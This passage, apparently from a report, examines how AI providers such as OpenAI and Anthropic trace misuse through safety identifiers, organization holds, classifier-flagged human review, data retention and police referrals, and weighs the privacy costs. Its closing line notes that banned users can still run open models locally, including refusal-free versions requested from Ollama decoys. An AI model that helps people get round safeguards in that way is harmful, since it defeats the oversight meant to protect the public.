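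OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a "safety identifier" that developers can attach to each request, a string that stays the same for a given user but doesn't reveal their name or email address. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one person, so the whole organization is less likely to lose access. This method depends on the developer knowing who its users are, and WildChat had no logins.

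When Anthropic puts an organization on hold, the organization's members can request a review, and Anthropic treats their own accounts separately if those accounts are in good standing. This limits the disruption, but people who rely on the organization's access still have to wait.

Companies that link accounts by internet address can also punish the wrong person, since many people may share an address. OpenAI doesn't explain in its community safety statement or O'Leary's letter which signals it uses to link accounts. It advises developers to consider usernames, email addresses and device IDs. These are more specific than an internet address, but a family may share a computer.

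### Keeping and reading conversations

A company must keep some record for months to notice a pattern that develops over that time. Saving only the flags would reveal less about users, but reviewers would then have no text to help them tell a thriller from a real plan. OpenAI's community safety statement doesn't specify how long the company keeps the records that reviewers use.

To address privacy concerns, OpenAI limits reviewers' access, has them work in secure systems and requires confidentiality. In its 2025 statement on child safety, OpenAI added that human experts review possible abuse only after a classifier flags it. These rules keep reviewers from reading most users' conversations, but they do little to reassure people whose innocent conversations trigger the classifiers every week.

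Governments can also obtain stored conversations. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for content, 620 for other user data, and 28 emergency requests.

OpenAI also contacts the police on its own initiative. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. To interpret the figure, readers would need to know how many accounts OpenAI reviewed and how many referrals turned out to involve a real danger. The company has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027.

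### Where there is no account to ban

A chatbot without logins can block an IP address or browser, but a visitor can change either one. Requiring an account would make persistent users easier to stop, but would also take away the anonymity that some people use such services for. This requirement would work best if new accounts were hard to get, which usually means asking for something like a phone number or proof of identity.

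A ban also doesn't stop people from running open models on their own machines, including the versions without refusals that some visitors requested from the Ollama decoys.
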